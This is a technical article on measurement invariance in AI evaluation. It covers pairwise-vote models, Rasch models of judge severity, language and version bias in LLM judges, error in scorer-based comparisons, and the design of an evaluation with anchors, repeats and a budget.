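Thurstonian item response models can combine votes on several questions, such as which response is more accurate and which is clearer. They build on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 idea that each option's appeal varies randomly around an average, and a person chooses whichever option appeals more at that moment. *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) explains that in the item response version, an option's appeal depends on the person's traits and the item's parameters.

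To measure responses instead of people, an analyst can give each response a latent quality η and each question *k* a loading λ in each context:

P(i beats j on question k in g) = Φ[λ<sub>kg</sub> (η<sub>i</sub> − η<sub>j</sub>)]

η has the same meaning as in the factor model, and Φ converts a lead into a probability using the normal distribution. If one response is one standard deviation better than another, it wins 82% of the votes on relevance when the loading of "relevant" is 0.9, and 66% when the loading is 0.4. Testing whether the loadings are the same in both contexts corresponds to testing metric invariance.

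Pairwise votes, however, have no counterpart of scalar invariance. The one-point drop in "safe" ratings in the earlier example would affect both responses equally and leave the vote unchanged. This protects the ranking, but it also means that votes can't show whether responses are less safe than they seemed without context. Simple votes also can't distinguish a lower loading from noisier judgments, because both move the results toward 50%.

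Pairwise votes give only partial information even about the variation in people's tastes. Cattelan gives two statistical models of choices among three options that predict exactly the same choices. In one, the appeal of each option varies independently and by the same amount. In the other, the second option's appeal has twice the variance of the first's, and some of the appeals are correlated. An analyst therefore can't conclude from votes alone that one AI model divides opinion more than another.

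Researchers already use these statistical models to study AI. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) has language models play personas and compare 30 pairs of statements on a seven-point scale. The language models are the test takers in that study. Applying the method to evaluations of their responses would mean treating the evaluators as the test takers and the responses as the items they compare.

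### Misfit that looks like a group difference

All these tests assume that Bradley–Terry or a similar model fits the votes within each group. If it doesn't, two groups with identical preferences can appear to disagree.

Bradley–Terry can fail when AI models are similar. Luce's 1959 choice axiom states that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. In pairwise votes, this implies that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, as in Bradley–Terry. The economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Listeners compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest.

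Bakshi and colleagues measured the strength of this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes by multiplying the gap between two strengths by a factor *k*:

logit P(i beats j) = k (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)

With *k* set to 1 for unrelated AI models, its estimated value was 1.12 for models from the same company, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.37 for versions of the same model. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. Votes from 2025 suggested the same pattern but were too few to estimate each factor precisely. In the larger dataset, correcting for this changed AI models' scores by only 2.2 points on average, so it hardly affects the overall ranking.

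Luce's axiom also covers choices among three options. Arena doesn't offer such choices, so Bakshi and colleagues tested them with four LLM judges. Replacing an unrelated response with a near-copy of response S raised the log-odds of choosing a third response over S by 0.10, which means the near-copy took votes disproportionately from S. When the researchers compared choices within the same prompt, the shift was only 0.03 and could have been due to chance, so some of the effect may arise because similar AI models do well on the same prompts.

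Suppose two versions of one AI model are 0.4 logits apart, judging by their results against other models. With a *k* of 1.37, direct votes between them will show a gap of 0.55. If one language group mostly compares the two versions directly and another mostly compares each version with other models, the gap will seem to differ between the groups by 0.15 logits, or 26 points, even though their preferences are the same. An evaluation can avoid this by showing both groups the same pairs in the same proportions, so that the misfit affects both equally.

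Before comparing groups, analysts can test whether a model that gives each item a single score fits the data. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, measure how far each pair's result is from the difference between the two items' fitted scores. They prove that this can detect poor fit only if the compared pairs form closed loops. If people compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, three scores can always be found that fit perfectly. The tests are mainly for results with a margin, such as basketball games, though the paper discusses an extension to wins and losses.

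*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applied a similar idea to 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of AI models. It simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best Bradley–Terry fit and found that the real votes contained more rock-paper-scissors patterns than 99% of the simulations, so a single set of strengths doesn't explain the votes well. But the votes came from many people and prompts, and mixing different preferences can produce such patterns even if each person is consistent.

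Careless voting can also look like a difference in preference. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) assumes that a person follows Bradley–Terry with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random. A lower *q* in one group shrinks all of that group's gaps between models, so the likelihood ratio test would detect a difference even if both groups prefer the same models.

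To check whether the groups differ only in how randomly they click, an analyst can add an intermediate fit in which the groups share the same strengths, except that one group's gaps between strengths are all larger or smaller by a common factor. For 28 AI models and two groups, shared strengths need 27 parameters, the common factor adds one, and separate strengths need 54. If separate strengths don't fit clearly better than shared strengths with the common factor, there is no good evidence that the groups rank the models differently. The common factor only approximates random clicking, but the approximation is good when the models are closely matched.

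### Testing a single question

Conventional DIF tests need more than one question. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) proposes a method for surveys that ask only one. It assumes that an answer such as "7 out of 10" reflects a position on a continuous scale, and that the cutoffs between answers are the same in every group. The model gives each group its own average and spread, and a penalty pulls the groups' estimates together so that small differences count for less. Padgett suggests looking more closely at any group whose average differs from the overall one by more than 0.255, which is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 60%.

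On a question about happiness, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey exceeded this limit over a wide range of penalties. But Padgett acknowledges that the method can't show whether Indonesians are happier or tend to give higher answers, or whether people in India vary more in their answers or the question distinguishes less well between happy and unhappy people there. The method therefore detects that groups answer differently but doesn't separate DIF from impact.

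An analyst could apply the same method to graded votes on one pair of AI models, ranging from "A is much better" to "B is much better". This would show whether A's average lead or the spread of opinion differs between contexts, but would leave the same ambiguity about the cause. Simple votes for A or B give only one percentage per context, which isn't enough to estimate both an average and a spread. Padgett recommends using several questions whenever possible.

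## When the evaluator is the part that changes

An unexpected result can come from a prompt, a question or an AI model that suits one group better, but it can also come from the evaluators. A strict evaluator gives the same response a lower rating than a lenient one does, and some evaluators are strict only about one language or topic. Exam boards have the same problem when several examiners mark essays, and psychometricians have developed statistical models for it.

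### Many-facet Rasch models

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, adds the evaluator to the Rasch model and uses ratings instead of right and wrong answers:

log [P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θ<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub>

Here θ<sub>n</sub> is the quality of response *n*, δ<sub>i</sub> is the difficulty of getting a high rating on question *i*, and α<sub>j</sub> is the severity of evaluator *j*. The threshold τ<sub>k</sub> is the extra quality it takes to move from rating *k* − 1 to rating *k*.

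Suppose a response has a quality of 2, the question has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between a 4 and a 5 is 1. For an evaluator with a severity of 0, the log odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are 2 − 0.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, so when the evaluator gives one of those two ratings, it is a 5 about 62% of the time. For an evaluator with a severity of 1, the log odds are −0.5, and it is a 5 about 38% of the time. An analyst can use the fitted model to attribute this gap to the evaluators if both rated some of the same responses, or if other evaluators' ratings link them. If each rated a different AI model with no such link, the analyst couldn't tell a strict evaluator from a weak AI model.

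Differential rater functioning occurs when an evaluator is stricter toward one group, language or context than toward another of equal quality. The model represents it with an extra term for evaluator *j* and group *m*:

log [P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θ<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub> − β<sub>jm</sub>

An evaluator with a β of 0.8 for German responses is 0.8 logits stricter about them than about other responses. But if every evaluator is equally strict about German, the fit will estimate a lower quality for the German responses. To detect a bias that all evaluators share, the analyst needs to know something about the responses' true quality, for example that they are translations of the same text.

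In a pairwise vote, severity cancels out, and so does β when both responses are in German. Evaluators can therefore rank German responses correctly while rating them all too low for a fair comparison with English ones.

### Nine LLM judges on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied this model to LLM judges of hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments about which 11,143 people had answered ten questions, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of these comments. In this study, θ measures how hateful a comment is, so a more severe judge flags comments less readily because it needs more evidence before choosing a more hateful category.

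A scale built only from the LLMs' answers put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The questions about respect, insult and attack were spaced similarly on both scales, but those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale. About 88% of both people and LLMs agreed that one comment about violence against disabled people was violent. But 75% of the people also considered it genocidal, compared with only one of the nine LLMs.

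Every LLM answered yes to the general question of whether a comment was hate speech more readily than its other answers would predict. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs read the severe questions literally and that safety training makes them apply the general label broadly. Their explanation is plausible, but they base it on a few comments where people and LLMs disagreed most.

On the human scale, all nine LLMs were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 was the closest at −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B the furthest at −1.27. The 1.09-logit difference means that Llama, the less severe of the two, had about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring categories. Across 33 LLMs, the more capable ones tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52. An operator who upgraded the judge might therefore see measured hate speech decline even though the comments hadn't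 changed.

The rating categories were also faulty. Each threshold should be higher than the one before, but the LLMs' thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. If it takes less to move from a 3 to a 4 than from a 2 to a 3, then 3 is never the most likely rating, and the five categories don't mark five steps. The LLMs still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance), so judges can agree closely while all misusing a scale in the same way. People had trouble with these categories too, and the genocide question had already been reduced to two answers because their thresholds were faulty.

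Sachdeva and Boudol first reversed the order of the questions to look for differential rater functioning. Most LLMs then flagged less, although the change was significant only for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful category fell by almost half.

Testing whether each LLM treated comments about 14 identity groups differently required 126 β terms, of which 82 were significant. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The LLMs generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. For comments about Black people, the less capable LLMs flagged more than expected, while the more capable ones generally flagged less.

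The β terms show that people and LLMs treat the groups differently, but they don't show which of them is biased. The expected ratings came from human judgments, so if people underestimated how hateful comments about Muslims were, a fair LLM would seem to flag them too readily.

### The same text in 23 languages

Researchers can use translations of the same text to detect a bias that all judges share. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic evaluators on the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four were LLM judges that rated responses from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which developers train to score responses.

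All eight evaluators gave significantly different scores to different languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic generally scored high, while English, French and Italian scored low. The LLM judges' average ratings differed by up to about half a point. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between the amount of text and the reward models' scores.

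The usual accuracy check measures how often an evaluator prefers the better of two responses in the same language, so it doesn't reveal whether the evaluator's scores shift between languages. The evaluators were often right more than 90% of the time, but when Zhou and colleagues accepted every response scoring above a single cutoff, the acceptance rate differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. The gap reached 34 points even among languages where accuracy was above 95%.

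In one example, two responses answered a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech. The better response challenged this premise and the worse one accepted it. A reward model scored the better response higher in both English and Ukrainian, but it gave the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. With the same cutoff for both languages, the worse response failed in English but its Ukrainian translation passed.

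A moderate shift in scores can produce a large gap in acceptance. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff accepts half of all responses. A language whose scores average half a standard deviation above the overall mean will have 69% of its responses accepted, and one whose scores average half a standard deviation below will have 31%. The evaluator can still rank the responses within each language perfectly.

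In the factor model's terms, scalar invariance fails, so average ratings are not comparable across languages. As with the stricter "safe" ratings, this can distort a ranking if the AI models are rated on different mixes of languages. Suppose one model is rated on 80% Hindi and 20% English responses, and an equally good model is rated on 20% Hindi and 80% English. If the judge rates Hindi responses half a point higher, the first model will lead by 0.3 points.

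Correcting for each language's average score reduced the acceptance gap by 61% on average. Much of the rest came from differences that a single correction per language can't fix. Of the variation left after the correction, 19% depended on the combination of language and item, so the judges favored a language more on some prompts than on others. Using a separate cutoff for each language also requires software that recognizes the language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English text and applied the English cutoff, the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

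Zhou and colleagues suspect that evaluators are more generous when they are uncertain about a language. Scores rose with several measures of uncertainty, but language still affected them when uncertainty was held constant. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed gaps of 14 to 33 points. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, so current judges may do better.

### Why stability isn't validity

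A judge that gives every response a 4 satisfies the definition of measurement invariance perfectly, but it can't tell good responses from bad ones.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties of a judge. Stability is the share of irrelevant edits after which the judge keeps its verdict, and sensitivity is the share of relevant edits after which it changes its verdict. Both measures are needed because a judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 on stability and 0 on sensitivity, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit gets the opposite scores.

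Seven LLM judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Irrelevant edits to the claims changed the formatting, tone or word order. Relevant edits either widened a claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins, or made the claim more certain, for instance by deleting "may". Three people labeled every edited pair without knowing which sentence was the original, and an edit counted as relevant only if at least two of them thought the edited sentence claimed more.

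The judges graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers set each judge's cutoff so that its stability was at least 0.90. At these cutoffs, stability averaged 0.945, but sensitivity averaged only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive at 0.561, while Llama 4 Scout had a stability of 0.979 but a sensitivity of only 0.093. The judges detected 38% of the changes in scope but only 26% of the changes in certainty.

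The low sensitivity partly reflects the cutoffs, because a judge whose cutoff favors stability may detect a small change without changing its verdict. The seven judges were also mostly small or inexpensive models. The stability figure of 0.945 may be too high, because it doesn't cover length, one of the features best known for swaying LLM judges. Human annotators couldn't agree on whether some edits that lengthened a sentence also changed its claim, so the researchers dropped those edits.

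High agreement with human votes doesn't prove validity either. Chen and colleagues trained a simple predictor on surface features, such as length and punctuation, and it matched 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. A judge could therefore score well above chance on MT-Bench without understanding either response.

### How an accurate scorer can distort a comparison

Many evaluations use an automatic scorer to count unsafe or false responses, then compare the counts between two conditions. Researchers usually justify the scorer with one accuracy figure for all responses combined, but this figure doesn't show whether the scorer makes the same errors in both conditions.

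Suppose a scorer checks for unsafe advice in 100 context-blind and 100 context-aware cases. In each condition, 40 responses are unsafe, and the scorer flags all of them, along with some safe ones.

| Condition | Truly unsafe | Safe but flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Context-aware | 40 | 14 | 54 |

The scorer classifies 184 of the 200 responses (92%) correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe responses found, is 0.91. But its flags show a difference of 12 percentage points where there is none.

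Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general equation. If *p* is the true share of unsafe responses in a condition, *a* is the share of safe responses the scorer flags, and *m* is the share of unsafe ones it misses, then the scorer's error in that condition is

b = a(1 − p) − mp

The error in the reported difference between two conditions equals the difference between their values of *b*. In the example, *b* is 14/60 × 0.6 = 0.14 in the context-aware condition and 2/60 × 0.6 = 0.02 in the context-blind one, which produces the false 12-point difference.

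Error rates that are equal across conditions are less dangerous but still distort the result. If the scorer flags 10% of safe responses and misses 10% of unsafe ones in both conditions, true unsafe shares of 20% and 60% become 26% and 58%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 32 but keeps its direction. A false difference can appear, or a real one can change direction, only if the error rates differ between conditions or the scorer is worse than guessing.

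Crayton tested a real scorer on six AI models' answers to questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The models answered under six different prompts, some of which pressed them to give a definite answer. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, but the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. A test across all six prompts didn't rule out chance as the cause of the differences.

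A comparison on 300 matched cases gives better evidence. Measured by the scorer, a follow-up prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. Measured by a separate reference judge, the increase was only 2.3 points and could have been zero. The scorer therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). In two other comparisons, the effect had the same direction under both measures. The reference judge was also an LLM, however. A second LLM gave the same 2.3 points, but both could share errors that people would have caught.

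Crayton also tried to correct one of the other comparisons using the error rates from the balanced sample. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. This interval is too wide to be useful because the error rates, based on only 48 responses per prompt, were too uncertain.

Extra text can also change a judge's ratings directly. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, studied AI models that revised their answers after reading what six named "peers" had said. Six LLM judges then rated each revised answer twice, once with the peers' comments visible and once without. When the comments were visible, some judges' ratings showed more peer influence and others' showed less, although the answers were identical.

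Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, and the fit passed its technical checks. But the ratings were weak when judges didn't have the answer key. They gave known-correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they had the key.

### Item response diagnostics for judges

Item response models can also test whether a judge is a consistent instrument before anyone compares it with people. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model, which treats each version as an item:

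logit P(rating ≥ k) = a<sub>p</sub>(θ − b<sub>pk</sub>)

The quality θ of each response is the same for all four versions, but each version *p* has its own discrimination *a* and thresholds *b*.

The fit yields two measures. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of quality within each rating varies between versions of the prompt, and should be below 0.1. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and should be above 0.7. No judge met both limits on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on three of the four criteria for news summaries, but not on coherence.

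Some failures came from the question rather than the judge. All seven judges had reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when answering yes or no to whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. On three other criteria for the same replies, most judges were more reliable with a five-point scale than with a three-point one.

For judgments of images, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the judges' scores were almost uncorrelated with human scores. Choi and colleagues conclude that the judges may have evaluated different aspects of the images than people did.

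Choi and colleagues found that, in the text example they examined, the judges' estimates of quality rose with human scores, but at a different rate. They take this as a sign that judges and people measure the same quality on different scales. This interpretation may be too generous, since the correlations for individual texts were only 0.2 to 0.5.

LLM judges and people can also find different cases difficult. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 LLM judges. The two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37. The researchers also measured how far each summary's ratings fell from the model's predictions, as a sign of how hard it was to judge on each criterion. On this measure, the correlation between people and LLMs was only 0.09.

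The LLM judges had more trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, while people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent. When Cong and colleagues used only the three human experts and the larger LLMs, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for difficulty stayed at 0.09. Random error probably explains part of this contrast, because each human difficulty score averages at most eight ratings. The largest LLM had only 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges might resemble people more.

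### Replacing the judge

Operators who use LLM judges will eventually replace them with newer versions, which can change the scores even when the responses stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrades make judges more accurate. They compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that accuracy improved significantly only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up, and only on two of the datasets.

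The more accurate judges were less biased, but they still showed some bias. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority didn't help much, because the judge tended to repeat its errors. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Combining different judges also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent, as Yang and colleagues found.

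Correcting the average score after an evaluator is replaced can fail, because the replacement may differ in more than severity. Zhang and Yang (2026) show this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine learning research proposals, then compared which proposals each version placed in its top 30%.

| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% | Change beyond same-version noise |
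|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because even the same version picks a partly different top 30% when it rescores the proposals. For Qwen and Mistral, this noise accounted for most of the change.

Each replacement had a different main effect. The new Qwen was more lenient about weak, average and strong proposals alike, so a change in severity describes its average fairly well. The new Gemma was stricter about weak proposals and more lenient about strong ones, which no single severity term can represent. It also separated flawed proposals from sound ones much better than the old version, so some of the change in its ranking was probably an improvement. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score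 but still wrote specific comments on each. Correcting its average would be pointless because its scores barely vary.

Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal left most of the gap in place, so the versions didn't differ merely because one knew more. The Mistral failure depended on the task and wording. It partly disappeared when the researchers rephrased the prompt, and it didn't occur when the same version reviewed code.

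Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge before it is used, with about 200 calls on a fixed set of anchor proposals. If the scores have collapsed, the operator shouldn't use the judge. If the ranking has changed by more than noise, the operator should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, recalibration is enough.

When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, this check correctly detected that the new version was stricter and needed recalibration, but it underestimated the effect. The two versions made different pass/fail decisions on 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the larger set. Recalibration based on the anchors reduced the disagreement in the larger set to 19%.

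## Designing an evaluation that can be compared across contexts

### Three meanings of "context-invariant"

An operator who asks for a "context-invariant" evaluation could mean one with the same model ranking for every user, the same rating scale for every user, or the same rule for evaluators to follow when working out what each user needs.

If quality depends on the user, an evaluation should not aim for the same ranking in every context. When Itzhak and colleagues switched the persona from beginner to advanced developer, the winner changed although the responses were identical. An operator could make such a ranking constant only by dropping the prompts on which users differ or by choosing a judge that ignores the user. One model may still be best for everybody, but the evaluation should not be designed to guarantee that result. A constant ranking can also hide large changes in scores.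 The three models that Kempermann and colleagues tested kept their order while their scores for highly vulnerable users fell by about two points.

If scores for beginners and experts are on the same scale, a 5 means the same quality in both contexts, and a one-point lead is equally large. Checking this requires anchors, which are responses of fixed quality that evaluators rate in both contexts.

An evaluation can use the same method in every context while its criteria vary with the user. For example, evaluators might always choose the response that brings the user closer to what they are trying to do, given what they already know. This rule can favor a long explanation for one user and three lines of code for another. It works only if evaluators who read the same description of a user derive similar criteria from it.

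People and LLM judges often apply different criteria when they read the same description, and they can do so even if they are equally strict. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked three people and five LLMs whether each of 3,969 facts about real users should affect the response to a particular prompt. The LLMs agreed closely with each other but marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did.

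### The question and the users

The design starts with a written statement of the construct, meaning what the evaluation is supposed to measure, and the intended comparison. For example, the construct could be how well a response serves the described user's purpose, and the comparison could be whether any model's lead over another differs between beginners and experts. Evaluators then know to judge for the user rather than for themselves, and the analyst has committed to a comparison before seeing any votes.

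The user descriptions should come from real conversations, though extracting accurate facts from them takes some work. Zhang and colleagues grouped conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, by IP address and had a language model list facts about each user. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of these facts compared with facts from synthetic conversations. GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful facts by cause, and more than half were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that somebody is learning French. Others attributed details of the task to the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter. In a trial with 250 facts, flagging unsupported ones and having the model revise them raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

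A random sample of WildChat users was no more varied than synthetic datasets, partly because many people only ask about coding. An operator should therefore sample each kind of user separately. Letting users correct their own descriptions also helps. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to draft a profile, which they could then edit.

### Crossing responses, users and evaluators

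Evaluators should judge each pair of responses both for a beginner and for an expert. The responses are the same in both contexts, so a difference in votes can't come from the models. Each evaluator should also judge for both kinds of user, so that a strict evaluator affects both contexts equally. For example, one evaluator could judge prompts 1 to 5 for beginners and prompts 6 to 10 for experts, while another does the reverse.

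Describing the user to the models is a separate treatment, because it changes the responses, and not always for the better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared two responses to their own past queries, one of which the model had written with access to facts about them. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the response that used these facts 39% of the time and the other 42% of the time. The facts seemed to help Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro (31% to 60%). These figures probably come from about 90 comparisons per model, and the researchers had selected pairs in which the facts made a large difference. Even so, Gemini's gap is about three standard errors from zero. A leaderboard that gave the description to both models and evaluators would mix the models' skill at using it with everything else it measures.

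Evaluators should vote on the overall winner and then rate both responses on accuracy, relevance, clarity, completeness and safety. Asking the same questions in every condition avoids the checklist confound in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment. The vote comes first so that the ratings don't influence it, although after the first pair evaluators will expect the questions.

### Anchors and anchoring vignettes

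Survey researchers have a well-developed method for finding anchors. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office.

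The same people also answered the question about five invented characters without clean drinking water. For example, Alison's neighbors support an opposition candidate who is about to win, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. These short descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Each character has the same amount of say no matter who reads the description, so people who rate Moses differently are using the scale differently. In China, 40% of respondents rated themselves below Moses. King and colleagues replaced each person's answer about themselves with its position relative to that person's ratings of the characters, which reversed the order of the two countries.

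An AI evaluation can use the same calculation with a weak and a strong anchor response.

| Evaluator | Weak anchor | Strong anchor | New response | Position of the new response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 6 | 5 | Between the anchors |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 4 | Above both anchors |

Q rates the new response lower than P does but thinks more highly of it. Two anchors also reveal changes that affect every question alike, which the factor model can't detect. If both anchors' ratings fall by a point when the user is an expert, evaluators have become stricter. If the gap between those ratings shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, the whole scale has contracted.

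The method requires two assumptions. Response consistency means that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured. This fails if an evaluator recognizes a vignette as a test and rates it more carefully. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level of quality in a vignette, apart from random error. This fails if experts notice a mistake in a vignette that beginners miss.

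The correction can help even if response consistency holds only roughly. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, explains that the correction subtracts the shift in vignette ratings from the shift in ordinary ratings. If a description of an expert lowers ordinary ratings by 1 point without any change in preference, and lowers vignette ratings by 0.7, a false difference of 0.3 remains. If it lowers vignette ratings by 2.5 points instead, the correction replaces an error of 1 point with an error of 1.5 points in the other direction.

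The evidence from surveys is mixed. The guide reports that Chinese respondents rated their eyesight higher than Slovakians did, although they did worse on an eye chart, and that vignettes corrected the order. But *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, which compared older people in eight African and Asian countries, found that both assumptions failed between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some of them.

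Anchors are hardest to find in the middle of the quality range, where they would be most useful, because the quality of a middling response usually depends on who is asking. A response that contradicts itself is bad for everybody, but the guide warns that extreme vignettes provide little information and recommends spacing them across the range of answers. To compare groups of evaluators, an operator can fix the user as well as the response. For instance, younger and older evaluators could all rate the same advice about coffee for the same man with hypertension. This doesn't work for comparing beginners with experts, since the user description is what changes. That comparison needs responses that are about equally good for both, such as a unit conversion with a correct but clumsy explanation.

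### Repeats and the order of the tests

Some votes will change even if nothing else does. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) repeated identical two-choice questions within the same survey and found that an average of 23% of people changed their answer. A few similar questions in between were enough to hide the repetition, and none of the 9,472 people in an earlier experiment with this layout mentioned noticing it. Clearer wording made little difference in four tests, so better instructions probably won't remove the problem. Most of these questions were about policies or candidates, and people may remember a long chatbot response better.

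An evaluation should repeat some comparisons with the same user description and others with a different one. If 23% of votes change when the description stays the same and 33% change when it differs, the description accounts for about ten percentage points. Without the unchanged repeats, an analyst might attribute the whole 33% to context.

The analyst can then run the tests in this order:

1. Use the repeats and anchors to check how consistent the votes are and whether strictness differs between contexts.
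2. Fit the factor model to the five ratings, with equal loadings and then with equal intercepts.
3. Add terms for each evaluator's severity, overall and by question. For nine LLM judges and ten questions about hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol found that 30 of the 90 judge-by-question terms were significant.
4. Fit the votes with shared strengths, then with a common stretching factor, then with separate strengths for each context.
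5. If separate strengths fit clearly better, find the topics where the change is concentrated and read the responses.

Measuring agreement between evaluators also requires a suitable statistic. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that the popular Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two evaluators judge every item. Krippendorff's alpha suits a large pool of evaluators in which different people judge different items.

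The results determine which comparisons are valid. If the loadings differ between contexts, the analyst can still rank the models within each context. If the loadings match and the gap between the anchors stays the same, the analyst can also compare the size of a model's lead across contexts. Comparing average quality between beginners and experts also requires equal intercepts and anchors whose level is the same for both groups.

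### A budget for two contexts, six models and 200 prompts

Six models form 15 pairs. Suppose 600 evaluators each make ten main comparisons, one repeat, and one comparison between a weak and a strong anchor.

| Part | Calculation | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Main votes | 200 prompts × 15 pairs × 2 contexts | 6,000 |
| Repeats | 600 evaluators × 1 | 600 |
| Anchors | 600 evaluators × 1 | 600 |

At four minutes each, the 7,200 comparisons take 480 hours. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid participants $14 an hour. At that rate, the comparisons would cost $6,720 before platform fees. Participants in that study judged about 15 pairs in half an hour, but they had to answer only one question per pair.

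Each pair of models gets 200 direct votes per context. Together with the votes against the other four models, these are as informative as 600 direct votes if the models are closely matched. The smallest shift that the evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is then

2.8 × √(8/600) = 0.32 logits

The table applies the same standard to other effects, assuming that half the repeats change the description and that anchor ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

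| Effect | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| One model's lead over another, all prompts | 0.32 logits (50% to 58% of votes) |
| The same lead within a topic of 50 prompts | 0.65 logits (50% to 66%) |
| Strictness toward the anchors | 0.34 points out of 7 |
| Votes that change when the description changes | 23% to 33% |

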